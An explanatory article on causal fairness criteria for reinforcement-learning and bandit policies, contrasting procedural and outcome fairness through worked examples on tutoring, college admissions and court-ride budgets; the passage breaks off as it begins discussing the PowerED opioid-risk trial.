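# Fair decisions or fair outcomes: causal fairness criteria for reinforcement-learning policies

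## Two ways a sensitive attribute can matter to a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of earlier choices which actions bring the most reward. The program produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what a decision-maker knows about a person to an action or to a probability for each possible action. When a policy is used to allocate loans, medical treatments or places on a course, people may object if it responds to a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose influence legislators or the decision-maker want to limit.

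A sensitive attribute can change what a policy does to a person and how the person fares as a result. In causal terms, procedural fairness limits the attribute's effect on decisions, and outcome fairness limits its effect on what people experience under the policy. These requirements permit different policies, and often no policy meets both.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a school chooses every Monday which pupils get an hour of tutoring that week. The state is what the school knows about a pupil that Monday, such as the latest test score and the number of absences. The action is to give the hour or withhold it. The reward is a number for the week's result, for instance the rise in the pupil's mark minus an amount for the tutor's time. A policy might be to tutor every pupil who scored below 60, or to give each of those pupils a 70% chance of getting the hour.

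An hour this week also changes next week's score, so a school that looked only at this week's reward could choose badly. The usual way to write down such a problem is the Markov decision process. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, define it by the possible states and actions, the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The school wants a large return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

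G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a gain of ten marks next week counts as nine now, and the same gain a week later counts as 8.1. The value of a policy is its expected return. It obeys a recursive equation, because the value of being in state s is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of whatever state s′ comes next:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

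Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking a in s leads to state s′.

Much of the work on fair policies concerns a single decision per person. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, treat such problems as the simple end of the field and use the standard name for them, bandit problems. The sum over weeks drops out, and the value of a policy is the expected result of one choice. For a yes-or-no decision, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, write it as

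V(π) = E[ π · Y(1) + (1 − π) · Y(0) ]

where π is the chance that a given person gets the positive decision. Y(1) and Y(0) are that person's potential outcomes, the results with and without it. Nobody ever sees both for the same person. The school has to estimate the missing one from other pupils, often using records of decisions that somebody else made under an older rule. As Frauen and colleagues stress, the older rule may itself have discriminated.

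### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

To say that an attribute affects a decision or a result, one needs a model of what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and by unobserved background factors. Three invented equations will do for the school:

- score = 60 − 10 × group + U₁
- tutoring = 1 if the score is below 60, otherwise 0
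- final mark = score + 8 × tutoring − 4 × group + U₂

The group is 0 or 1. The ten points might come from weaker primary schools, and the four points from an examiner who marks group 1 more harshly. U₁ and U₂ are unrecorded background factors, such as how well a pupil slept before the test. Given the group and these factors, the equations determine everything else.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Tutoring everybody means replacing the middle equation with "tutoring = 1", which causal researchers write as do(tutoring = 1). This is different from looking up the tutored pupils in the school's records. Under the old rule, those pupils have low scores, so their final marks may well be lower than everyone else's even though tutoring adds eight marks to each. Adopting a new policy is also an intervention. The survey by Deng and colleagues calls it soft because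 the action gets a new equation but still depends on the state.

A counterfactual question concerns a particular person, such as how a pupil in group 1 who scored 55, got tutoring and finished with a mark of 62 would have done in group 0. To answer it, we first infer the pupil's background factors from the record. U₁ must be 5, because 60 − 10 + 5 = 55, and U₂ must be 3, because 55 + 8 − 4 + 3 = 62. We then change the group to 0 and recompute everything with the same U₁ and U₂. The score becomes 65, the pupil gets no tutoring, and the final mark is 68. Textbooks call these three steps abduction, action and prediction, where "action" means the change to the model, not an action taken by the policy.

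The six extra marks are the sum of effects along three causal paths. The better score adds ten marks, the milder examiner adds four, and the loss of the tutor takes away eight. The examiner's four marks are a direct effect of the group on the mark. The other two effects are indirect because they pass through mediators, the score and the tutoring. To isolate the direct effect, we keep the score at 55 and the tutoring in place, and change the group only in the last equation, which gives a mark of 66. In *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) average such differences over a population to get the natural direct effect, which they use to detect whether the environment itself favours one group, whatever the policy does.

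In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat the sensitive attribute as a fixed context of the whole process. In their equations, each new state depends on the attribute, the previous state, the previous action and a background factor, and each reward also depends on the attribute. In a process with weekly decisions, a disadvantage in the first week can therefore carry through the chain of states to the tenth, and the attribute can add to it every week.

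All of this depends on having the right equations, which researchers can rarely get from data alone. According to a theorem the survey cites, records of what happened are almost never enough to determine what would have happened to the same people under other conditions. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, usually as a graph.

### What the decision-maker controls

Most work on fair policies uses a graph with four nodes: the sensitive attribute, the covariates (everything else the decision-maker knows about the person), the action and the outcome. Arrows run from the attribute to the other three nodes, from the covariates to the action and the outcome, and from the action to the outcome. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this graph with a dashed line from the attribute to the covariates because that influence is often uncertain.

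The decision-maker chooses the equation for the action and so controls which arrows lead into it in the causal graph. Procedural fairness restricts those arrows. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the policy's inputs removes only its direct arrow to the action, so the attribute can still affect the action through the covariates. The rule "tutor everyone below 60" doesn't use a pupil's group as an input, but the pupil in the example still got tutoring because of their group, through its effect on their score.

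Whether that counts as unfair depends on the definition. Bian and colleagues give one version of action fairness under which people with the same covariates must have the same chance of each action, whatever their group. The school's rule meets this requirement. Frauen and colleagues also use the term action fairness, but they require the action to be statistically independent of the attribute. The rule fails this test because more pupils from group 1 score below 60. It also fails counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's chance of each decision would have been the same if the attribute had been different. Other definitions forbid the attribute's influence along some paths and allow it along others. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) note that choosing people at random with equal probability satisfies counterfactual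 fairness and its path-by-path variants, so a decision-maker can always comply with these criteria.

Outcome fairness has no such fallback. It restricts the causal arrows into the outcome, and examiners, employers, landlords or human biology determine most of those. The policy affects the outcome only through its actions. If the attribute also affects the outcome by other routes, the actions have to offset that effect, which usually requires them to differ by group. Whether they can offset it enough depends on how each group responds to the action.

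In *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*, Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019) base their argument on the difference between predictions, which a designer fully controls, and impacts, which they define as real-world events that decisions cause jointly with factors outside anyone's control, such as society's biases. In their example, two neighbours of different races have equal qualifications, and a housing agency can pay for only one of them to move somewhere with better transport links. If the majority-race neighbour moves, that neighbour earns $100,000 a year five years later and the other earns $10,000, because the move prompts others to leave and property prices fall in the old neighbourhood. If the other neighbour moves instead, that neighbour earns $50,000 and the majority-race neighbour earns $60,000. Total income is $110,000 either way, so a policy that only maximises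 the total may pick either.

Their remedy caps how much better off a person may be than the same person would have been with another race. It places no limit on how much worse off a person may be. Suppose the cap is zero and each neighbour stands in for the other's counterfactual self. Subsidising the majority-race neighbour then breaks the cap, because that person would be $90,000 ahead. Kusner and colleagues accept subsidising the other neighbour because they check the recipient, who would still be $10,000 behind. But their formula applies to everyone, and the majority-race neighbour would be $10,000 ahead. A strict reading of a zero cap therefore rules out both subsidies. The agency can make the gap much smaller by choosing the right recipient, but no action available to it closes the gap.

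### Two groups, with plenty of help and with too little

A smaller example shows what each requirement costs and who pays. Let the school make a single decision, to tutor a pupil or not, and let the outcome be passing the year. In group 0 the chance of passing is 0.3 without tutoring and 0.7 with it. In group 1 it is 0.2 without and 0.5 with. The groups are equal in size, the school can see nothing else about the pupils, and group membership is itself the cause of the difference. If the school tutors a share h₀ of group 0 and a share h₁ of group 1, choosing by lot within each group, the pass rates are

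group 0: 0.3 + 0.4 × h₀  
group 1: 0.2 + 0.3 × h₁

Procedural fairness requires h₀ = h₁. The gap between the groups' pass rates is then 0.1 + 0.1 × h, where h is the common share. This gap is never zero and grows as the school tutors more pupils, because each hour of tutoring helps group 0 more. Outcome fairness requires equal pass rates, so h₀ = 0.75 × h₁ − 0.25. No pair of shares between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions.

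If the school has enough tutors for everyone, tutoring all pupils is procedurally fair and also has the highest value, with pass rates of 0.7 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. Group 1 can't rise above 0.5 because all of its pupils already have a tutor, so the school can equalise outcomes only by lowering group 0's pass rate. The best policy with equal outcomes tutors all of group 1 and half of group 0, and both groups pass at a rate of 0.5. This lowers group 0's pass rate by 0.2 without raising group 1's, which critics call levelling down.

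If there are only enough tutors for half of all pupils, an hour of tutoring that one group gives up can go to the other, which changes the comparison.

| Supply of tutoring | Policy | Share tutored, group 0 / group 1 | Pass rate, group 0 / group 1 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all | Tutor everyone | 1 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Enough for all | Best with equal outcomes | 0.50 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 |
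| Enough for half | Highest average | 1 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Enough for half | Equal treatment | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.425 |
| Enough for half | Best with equal outcomes | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.414 |

Under scarcity, moving from equal treatment to equal outcomes raises group 1's pass rate from 0.35 to about 0.41 and lowers group 0's from 0.5 to the same figure. In a school of a thousand pupils, 414 pass instead of 425. That loss of 11 passes seems modest beside the loss of 100 when tutors are plentiful. Giving every tutoring hour to group 0 would maximize the total at 450 passes, but four in five pupils in group 1 would fail. Procedural fairness therefore also lowers the total here, by 25 passes.

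Outcome fairness also has weaker forms. Frauen and colleagues define envy-free fairness, which lets the groups' average results differ by up to a chosen tolerance. With plenty of tutors and a tolerance of 0.1, the school can tutor three quarters of group 0, which then passes at a rate of 0.6. Max-min fairness requires only that the worse-off group do as well as possible. When tutors are plentiful, tutoring everyone, including all of group 0, achieves this. More generally, Frauen and colleagues prove that if a policy may use the attribute freely, some policy with the highest possible value always satisfies max-min fairness, so the requirement alone doesn't lower the best achievable value. Their proof assumes no limit on how many people can get help. With tutors for half the school, max-min fairness does lower that value, and it selects the same shares as strict equality, 0.29 and 0.71.

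Deng and colleagues extend this point to repeated decisions in their paper on sources of unfairness. They argue that if the environment directly disadvantages a group, a policy aimed at equal long-term well-being has to treat the groups differently to compensate. If the environment doesn't disadvantage either group, differences in treatment should be minimal, because they can themselves create a gap in well-being.

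### What the two requirements are called

The term "procedural fairness" predates these criteria and covers more in law. The Australian Law Reform Commission divides it into a fair hearing rule and a rule against bias. The hearing rule requires decision-makers to warn people of a decision that would harm their interests, tell them the case against them and let them answer it. Crown Law's *Q9*, a guide for New Zealand's public decision-makers, adds that fairness may require time to prepare and reasons for the decision. Psychologists study whether people feel a process was fair. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, links that feeling to voice and neutrality in how an authority decides, and to trust and respect in how it treats the person.

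A causal limit on decisions corresponds at most to neutrality and the rule against bias. A school that assigned tutoring by secret lottery would satisfy the strictest such limit without hearing from parents or giving reasons. This may matter in practice because people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair, according to the research reviewed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and an unexplained constraint inside the algorithm does little to strengthen that belief.

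Machine-learning researchers who work on prediction use "procedural fairness" and "outcome fairness" differently from those who work on policy learning. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), the procedure is how a model arrives at its predictions, and it is fair when explanations of those predictions are similar across groups. "Outcome fairness" is easier to misread. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) uses the term for equal rates of positive predictions and equal error rates. In policy learning, the rate of positive decisions is part of the procedure, and the outcome is what happens to people afterwards.

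The distinction entered policy learning gradually. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari et al., 2016) opened this area of study, but its criterion does not mention race or sex. It only forbids an algorithm from favouring one action over another unless the favoured action has higher long-term value. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) introduced causal paths from a sensitive attribute and constrained the attribute's unwanted effects on decisions and outcomes together. They believed this was the first attempt to combine algorithmic fairness with policy learning, with the possible exception of Jabbari and colleagues' work. Kusner and colleagues presented their "discriminatory impact problem" at the same conference as Nabi and colleagues.

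The terminology began to settle only later, and it still varies. Frauen and colleagues wrote of action fairness and value fairness in 2023. Bian and colleagues prefer action fairness and outcome fairness, and Zhang and colleagues describe that work in the same terms. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses "long-term fairness" for an outcome-side requirement that groups differ little in how much their members' qualifications can be expected to improve. In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023), Plecko and Bareinboim use "outcome control" for the task of choosing decisions to improve an outcome, not as a synonym for outcome fairness. Their basic fairness condition for this task restricts the decisions.

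The classification most likely to cause confusion is that of Nilforoshan and colleagues, who also sort causal definitions of fairness into two families. The first limits the effect of attributes on decisions and matches procedural fairness. The second concerns the effect of decisions on disparities, but it differs from outcome fairness despite the similar description. A typical definition in this second family requires a college to admit the same proportion of applicants from each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. This condition refers to potential outcomes, but it equalises admission rates. A college could satisfy it exactly while graduation rates differed widely between the groups, because the share of applicants who would graduate differed to begin with.

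## Admitting students without letting race affect the decision

Nilforoshan and colleagues compare causal criteria of fairness using a hypothetical college that knows only each applicant's race and admissions test score, and has places for half of those who apply. In their causal graph, race affects the educational opportunities an applicant has before college. Those opportunities affect the applicant's preparation, which in turn affects the test score. They also affect the score directly, for example through coaching. The college bases its decision on race and score, and graduation depends on preparation and the decision. Researchers dispute whether race can be a cause in this sense, but the causal criteria all assume that it can.

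The college admits an applicant of race a with score t with probability π(a, t). Race is 0 or 1, and group 1 has fewer opportunities on average. The decision D is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection.

### Four limits on the influence of race

The mildest limit is to leave race out of the inputs, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call fairness through unawareness. For the college it means

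π(0, t) = π(1, t) for every score t.

Any rule that uses only scores meets this criterion, including a single cut-off that hardly anyone in group 1 reaches. Leaving race out can even introduce unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. A linear model that includes both race and colour can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, so an insurer that uses it no longer overcharges them.

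A college can also rule out a direct effect of race on the decision. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give the formula for the average direct effect, which has to be zero:

E[ D(1, T(0)) ] − E[ D(0, T(0)) ] = 0

T(0) is the score a person would have in group 0, and D(1, T(0)) is the decision if the college saw that score together with race 1. Software that receives only scores always satisfies the formula, but an admissions officer may not, because a name or a photograph can reveal race even when the form doesn't ask for it. The formula is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel. A college could favour half of its applicants because of their race, penalise the other half, and still satisfy the formula. Kusner and colleagues reject purely average criteria for this reason.

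Path-specific fairness forbids race to affect the decision along a chosen set of causal paths, Π, and permits the others:

E[ D_Π(a′) | W ] = E[ D | W ]

Here D_Π(a′) is the decision an applicant would get if race changed to a′ only along the paths in Π. The comparison is conditional on W, which is all or part of what the college knows about the applicant. Chiappa and Gillam motivate this criterion with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They consider the influence of sex through department choice fair and would allow it.

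Counterfactual fairness closes every path. With X standing for race and score together, it requires

E[ D(a′) | X ] = E[ D | X ].

D(a′) is the decision an applicant would receive if their race were changed to a′ and the change carried through all causal paths. If sex were treated the same way at Berkeley, differences in department choice would not justify a gap in admission rates between men and women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that a counterfactually fair process there admits men and women at equal overall rates if no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables.

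The simplest way to keep race from affecting the decision is to use only variables that race does not affect. The college in the example has no such variables, so it can hold a lottery or look for a rule under which the different influences of race cancel out.

Because of that second possibility, a policy can satisfy the broadest limit and violate the narrower ones. If lost opportunities lowered the score of every applicant in group 1 by exactly eight points, the college could add eight points back. Changing an applicant's race would then not change the decision, so the policy would be counterfactually fair, even though it uses race as an input and gives it a direct effect. A single cut-off for the unadjusted scores would be unaware but counterfactually unfair, because changing an applicant's race would still change their score. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, stresses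 in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that taking the sensitive attribute into account is a core feature of counterfactual fairness.

### Changing one applicant's race along one path

An admissions committee might accept that race affects decisions through preparation but object to its effect through test coaching or cultural bias in the test. It would then forbid only the path race → opportunity → score → decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues give equations for their college, which make it possible to follow one applicant through the graph:

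- opportunity = 1 − race + U₁
- preparation = opportunity + U₂
- score = 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + 7 × U₃

An applicant in group 1 with U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = 0 has an opportunity value of 1, a preparation value of 2, and a score of 50 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 64. Changing race to 0 along the forbidden path raises opportunity to 2 only where it enters the score directly. Preparation stays at 2 because the path from opportunity to preparation is allowed. The score becomes 50 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 70. The decision rule receives this new score and the applicant's actual race, since the direct path from race to the decision is also allowed. If the college admits everyone above 66, it rejects this applicant but would have admitted the same person without the forbidden influence.

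A second applicant in group 1 has less opportunity and preparation but does unusually well on test day. The college sees the same race and score for both applicants.

| Applicant | Opportunity | Preparation | Test-day factor U₃ | Actual score | Score with race changed along the one path | Score with race changed along all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 1 | 2 | 0 | 64 | 70 | 76 |
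| Lucky on the day | 0 | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 | 73 |

Changing race helps the well-prepared applicant more, because opportunity and preparation reinforce each other in the last equation. The college can't tell the two applicants apart, so it can't know which counterfactual score belongs to whom. This uncertainty strongly affects which policies the criteria allow.

### Inferring what race did not affect

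When race affects every recorded variable, a school can try to infer unrecorded variables that race does not affect. Kusner and colleagues did so with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the entrance exam. In one model, they assume that an unrecorded trait, knowledge, raises all the grades and scores but does not depend on race or sex. In another, they assume that race and sex add a fixed amount to each score, and they predict from what remains after subtracting that amount.

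The typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all the inputs and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.918 for the model that subtracts fixed amounts and 0.929 for the knowledge model. These two fair models had errors 5% to 6% larger than the model with all the inputs. It isn't clear how much of this is a real loss, because Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias the first-year grades too, so a predictor that matched those grades more closely would partly be matching the bias.

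Newer methods lose less accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) compares Black and white students in the same survey, but its set-up is different, and the knowledge model's error there is 1.086. The new method has almost the same error as a rival method (1.054 against 1.052) and a much lower unfairness score (0.009 against 0.088). Its guarantee still depends on the causal model. If the inferred trait contains information about race, the predictions can remain biased even when the unfairness score is low.

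These are predictions of grades, and a college also has to decide whom to admit when places are short.

### A hundred thousand simulated applicants

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated that decision with a pool of 100,000 applicants, a third of them in group 1, and places for half. They gave the college a utility for admitting an applicant with race and score x:

u(x) = E[ Y(1) | X = x ] + λ · 1[race = 1]

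Y(1) is 1 if the applicant would graduate if admitted. The weight λ represents how much the college values diversity. The paper sets λ to ¼, so membership of group 1 counts as much as 25 percentage points in the chance of graduating. The utility also counts students who would have graduated elsewhere anyway, so it does not measure how much admission helps a person.

Besides path-specific and counterfactual fairness, they tested criteria from their other family. The main one is counterfactual equalized odds, described earlier. It requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and separately among those who would not. In symbols, D must be independent of race given Y(1). Principal fairness is similar but also conditions on Y(0).

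For each of these criteria the best policy is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the admission chances π(x), one for each combination of race and score. If p(x) is the share of applicants with combination x, the college has to

maximise Σ p(x) · u(x) · π(x)  
subject to Σ p(x) · π(x) ≤ ½ and 0 ≤ π(x) ≤ 1,

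together with the fairness constraint. For counterfactual fairness this is one equation for each x and each race a′:

π(x) = Σ P(x′ | x, a′) · π(x′)

where P(x′ | x, a′) is the probability that an applicant with combination x would have had combination x′ if their race had been a′. An applicant's chance must equal the average chance over all the applicants they might have been. A computer can solve such a program quickly. Finding the counterfactual probabilities that go into it is much harder.

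Every constrained policy in the simulation was strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that another feasible policy was better under every utility of this form, whatever non-negative weight it put on diversity. The alternative produced more graduates and admitted more students from group 1. Under counterfactual fairness, and under path-specific fairness for the path through the test, the best policy was to admit each applicant with probability ½, regardless of score.

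The college can easily improve on that lottery, which admits about 16,700 of the 33,300 applicants in group 1. If it instead admits the higher-scoring half of each group, it gets the same number of students from group 1 and more graduates. It can then give up a few of the extra graduates to admit more of group 1, and still have more of both than under the lottery.

### Why efficient policies almost never comply

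The result does not depend on the numbers in the simulation. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. Similar results hold for principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. These results assume that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants of the same race, though they may disagree about diversity.

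The reason is that an undominated policy has fewer cut-offs to adjust than conditions to meet. Such a policy must admit the most promising applicants within each race. Otherwise the college could swap an admitted student for a more promising one of the same race, and every decision-maker would approve. With two races, an undominated policy therefore consists of two cut-offs. Under counterfactual equalized odds, these cut-offs must meet three conditions: fill the available places, equalise admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and equalise them among applicants who would not. Filling the places and matching the rates of future graduates generally fixes both cut-offs, so the rates among the remaining applicants match only by coincidence. If a few of these applicants had scored just above a cut-off instead of just below it, their rates would no longer match.

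"Almost every" distribution means all distributions except a set with zero volume. With a finite number of applicant types, a distribution is a list of shares that add up to one, and the set of all such lists has a volume. The lists for which an efficient policy complies have zero volume, just as a single point has zero area. Continuous test scores make the space of distributions infinite-dimensional, where no ordinary measure of volume works, so Nilforoshan and colleagues use a mathematical substitute called prevalence.

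The exceptions to the theorem form a set of zero volume, but they can include important cases. If both races have the same distribution of scores and prospects, a single cut-off satisfies counterfactual equalized odds and is efficient. If the distributions are similar, a college that tolerated a gap of one percentage point in admission rates could still use an efficient policy. The theorem covers only exact equality and does not measure how much a compliant policy loses. It also assumes that utilities vary smoothly across applicants. When many applicants share exactly the same utility, more policies can be efficient.

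The theorem does not cover one of the paper's criteria, counterfactual predictive parity, which is weaker than the others. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share in each race would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes meet this criterion. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it cannot in a common situation, when group 1 has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances within each race follow beta distributions, a standard family of bell-like curves.

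### When only a lottery complies

Theorem 2 explains why the simulated college had to ignore its test. The argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual fairness with a finite number of possible scores.

Let p be the highest chance of admission that the policy gives to anyone, and suppose it goes to applicants in group 0 who score 70. With a different race, such an applicant would be in group 1 and might have a different score. That score depends on preparation and luck, which the college does not observe, so suppose that any score is possible. The fairness equation then requires the average chance over all the scores in group 1, weighted by their probabilities, to equal p. No chance is higher than p, so the average can equal p only if everyone in group 1 has chance p. Any other applicant in group 0 would also have chance p with a different race, so their actual chance must be p too. The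 policy therefore gives every applicant the same chance of admission, as a lottery would.

The college may use information that race does not affect. In a version of the example that adds age as an input, the college could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the same argument to the single path through the test. Their proof changes the race that the college sees along with the score, but in their worked example the college still sees the applicant's actual race, because the direct path is allowed. The argument then applies only among applicants of the same race, and the college may hold a separate lottery for each race with different odds. Scores are useless in both cases, so the policy is still dominated.

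The theorem fails if changing race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. A cut-off that is higher for group 0 by that amount is then counterfactually fair, because changing a student's race would move their score and their cut-off equally, leaving the decision unchanged. In the simulated college, the shift varies between students only because of one term, the product of opportunity and preparation. Without it, changing race along all paths would move every score by exactly eight points. Admitting the top half of each group would then be counterfactually fair, and no other policy would offer both more graduates and more students from group 1.

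With the product term included, moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises the score by nine points on average. The standard deviation of this gain is only about two points, compared with more than eleven for the group's scores. Even this small variation forces a lottery, because the criterion demands exact equality for every applicant. Two well-chosen cut-offs would still give most applicants the same decision with either race, and would fail the criterion noticeably only for people within a few points of a cut-off.

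Nilforoshan and colleagues expect fixed shifts to be rare in practice, since race probably affects scores in complicated ways. But researchers who build fair predictors often assume them. The law-school model that subtracts fixed amounts does this, as does Chiappa and Gillam's linear example, in which the fair prediction is the ordinary one minus a constant for one group. Chiappa and Gillam also offer a method for more complicated relationships, which estimates each person's background factors and recomputes the affected variables without the unfair influence.

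No one can tell from data which assumption is right. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity, meaning that groups have equal rates of positive decisions, needs only a trivial change to be counterfactually fair. Silva replied with a counterexample. If a college ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they score above their own group's average, both groups have equal admission rates. But the ranking is counterfactually fair only if each applicant would have kept the same place with a different race, which requires a perfect correlation between the scores applicants would have had with one race and with the other. Each person has only one of those scores, so the correlation cannot be observed, even in an experiment. Two colleges with identical records could therefore make different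 assumptions, and one would have to hold a lottery while the other could use cut-offs.

### Whose preferences decide the matter

Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that every stakeholder who has neutral or positive preferences for academic preparedness and diversity would reject the constrained policies. This is true only of stakeholders who care about nothing else. A stakeholder may also believe that a college owes each applicant a decision that race doesn't influence, whatever the consequences. No value of λ can represent that belief, because it concerns how the decision is made. A stakeholder who holds it can accept both theorems and still prefer the compliant policy.

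The theorems are a bigger problem for anyone who adopts a causal criterion to help group 1, because another available policy would admit more of that group and produce more graduates. The lottery should trouble even people who value equal treatment for its own sake. Few people who object to race influencing admissions want colleges to ignore academic ability, so a formula that allows only a lottery probably doesn't express their objection accurately.

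*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) examines path-specific fairness using an example in which interviewers evaluate candidates. The individual-level version seems too strong in this example because it constrains the policy even when the evaluations contain no systematic bias. A weaker version, which replaces individual counterfactuals with the effects of interventions, can approve policies that are intuitively unfair. Judging by the simulation, allowing small departures from equality near a cut-off looks more promising, though someone would have to decide how small they should be.

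Silva defends counterfactual fairness against several critics but does not discuss Nilforoshan and colleagues. Silva says the criterion determines which information a prediction may use, but not its objective. A coin flip satisfies it, as does the most accurate prediction possible with the permitted information. A law school could predict grades this way and then allocate places by a separate rule, which might reserve some places for applicants from particular backgrounds. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion by itself to guarantee Pareto-optimal allocations has "seriously misunderstood it".

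This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the criterion alone produces poor policies. But the theorems concern a college that applies the criterion to decisions, and the abstract of the 2017 paper describes it as a property of decisions. Silva concedes that the abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably. If only the prediction has to be fair, the college no longer limits the effect of race on the decision, because the rule for allocating places can reintroduce it.

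Silva also raises a harder problem about outcomes. A student may get a place because the college allowed for the effect of past barriers on their score, and then face the same barriers at college. A fair admission decision would not reduce that student's higher risk of failing. Silva suggests sharing the burden of failure, for instance through fast transfers to a more suitable programme, so that colleges do not reject such applicants to protect themselves.

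Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and put the preference for diversity into the utility. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, develop this approach for a public defender's office that has money for some rides to court. People who miss a court date risk arrest and jail. The office first asks the people concerned what they would trade for what, and then finds the policy π that maximises

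U(π) = E[ r ] − Σ λ_g · | C_g − C |

within its budget. Here r is the worth of each decision and its result, such as a client's appearance in court. C_g is spending per client in group g, C is spending per client overall, and λ_g is the penalty for a difference between them. This too is a linear program. If the office has no past data on rides, an algorithm can learn while the scheme runs. It offers some rides, observes who turns up, updates its estimates and solves the problem again.

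Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 65,193 court dates in Santa Clara County, California, to illustrate the trade-off between court appearances and equal spending. They assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears in court and that rides cost $5 a mile each way. With a budget of $50,000 a year and no penalty for unequal spending, the policy with the most appearances per dollar spends $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because white clients tend to live closer to the courthouse. Strictly equal spending would pay for fewer rides, and more people would miss their court dates. Whoever sets λ_g has to choose one of these results or a compromise between them.

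For an earlier draft, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 Americans about a similar choice in an imaginary district where Black residents live farther from the court. Most were willing to accept fewer court appearances so that more rides went to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both wanted, on average, about half of the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. The researchers treat this variation as a reason to ask people about each case instead of imposing one rule. The variation also makes it hard to say whose λ_g the office should use. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) also criticises common fairness definitions from a consequentialist perspective. It lists the difficulty of combining many people's judgements as a problem with this approach, along with uncertainty about consequences and the subjectivity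 of the values people attach to them.

Also, even with the penalty, the best policy will spend less on one group if unequal spending brings enough additional court appearances. Someone who thinks equal treatment is a right would have to set λ_g so high that the penalty becomes a constraint again.

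## Assigning counsellor calls to patients week after week

In the PowerED trial in Michigan, software decided every week how to support each patient at risk of misusing prescription opioids, whereas a college decides only once about each applicant. Researchers, including two who worked on the trial, have since used its records to develop counterfactually fair policies for repeated decisions.

Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, report on the 228 patients who received the PowerED programme. All of them had gone to one of two emergency departments because of pain, and had reported some opioid misuse in the previous three months. For twelve weeks, an automated phone system called them up to five times a week to ask about their pain and their use of opioids. Once a week, the software chose one of three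 forms of support:

- a recorded call of less than five minutes with motivational messages
- a recorded call of five to ten minutes about risks and ways to change behaviour
- a 20-minute live call with a counsellor

The software's goal was to minimise a weekly risk score from 1 to 7. Patients who took no opioids that week scored 1. Others scored higher if they took more than their prescription allowed, took someone else's pills, or used opioids to deal with problems such as anxiety or poor sleep.

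A bandit algorithm chose the type of call for each patient. It used the results so far to predict, from the patient's state, the risk score that each type of call would lead to. The state included recent pain, how much the pain interfered with the patient's life, weeks in the programme and some measurements from enrolment, but not ethnicity or sex. If a live call and a recorded call had the same predicted result, the algorithm chose the recorded one to save counsellors' time. The share of live calls fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks of the trial to 16.4% after 125 weeks, while patients' risk scores improved.

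### How ethnicity can matter without being an input

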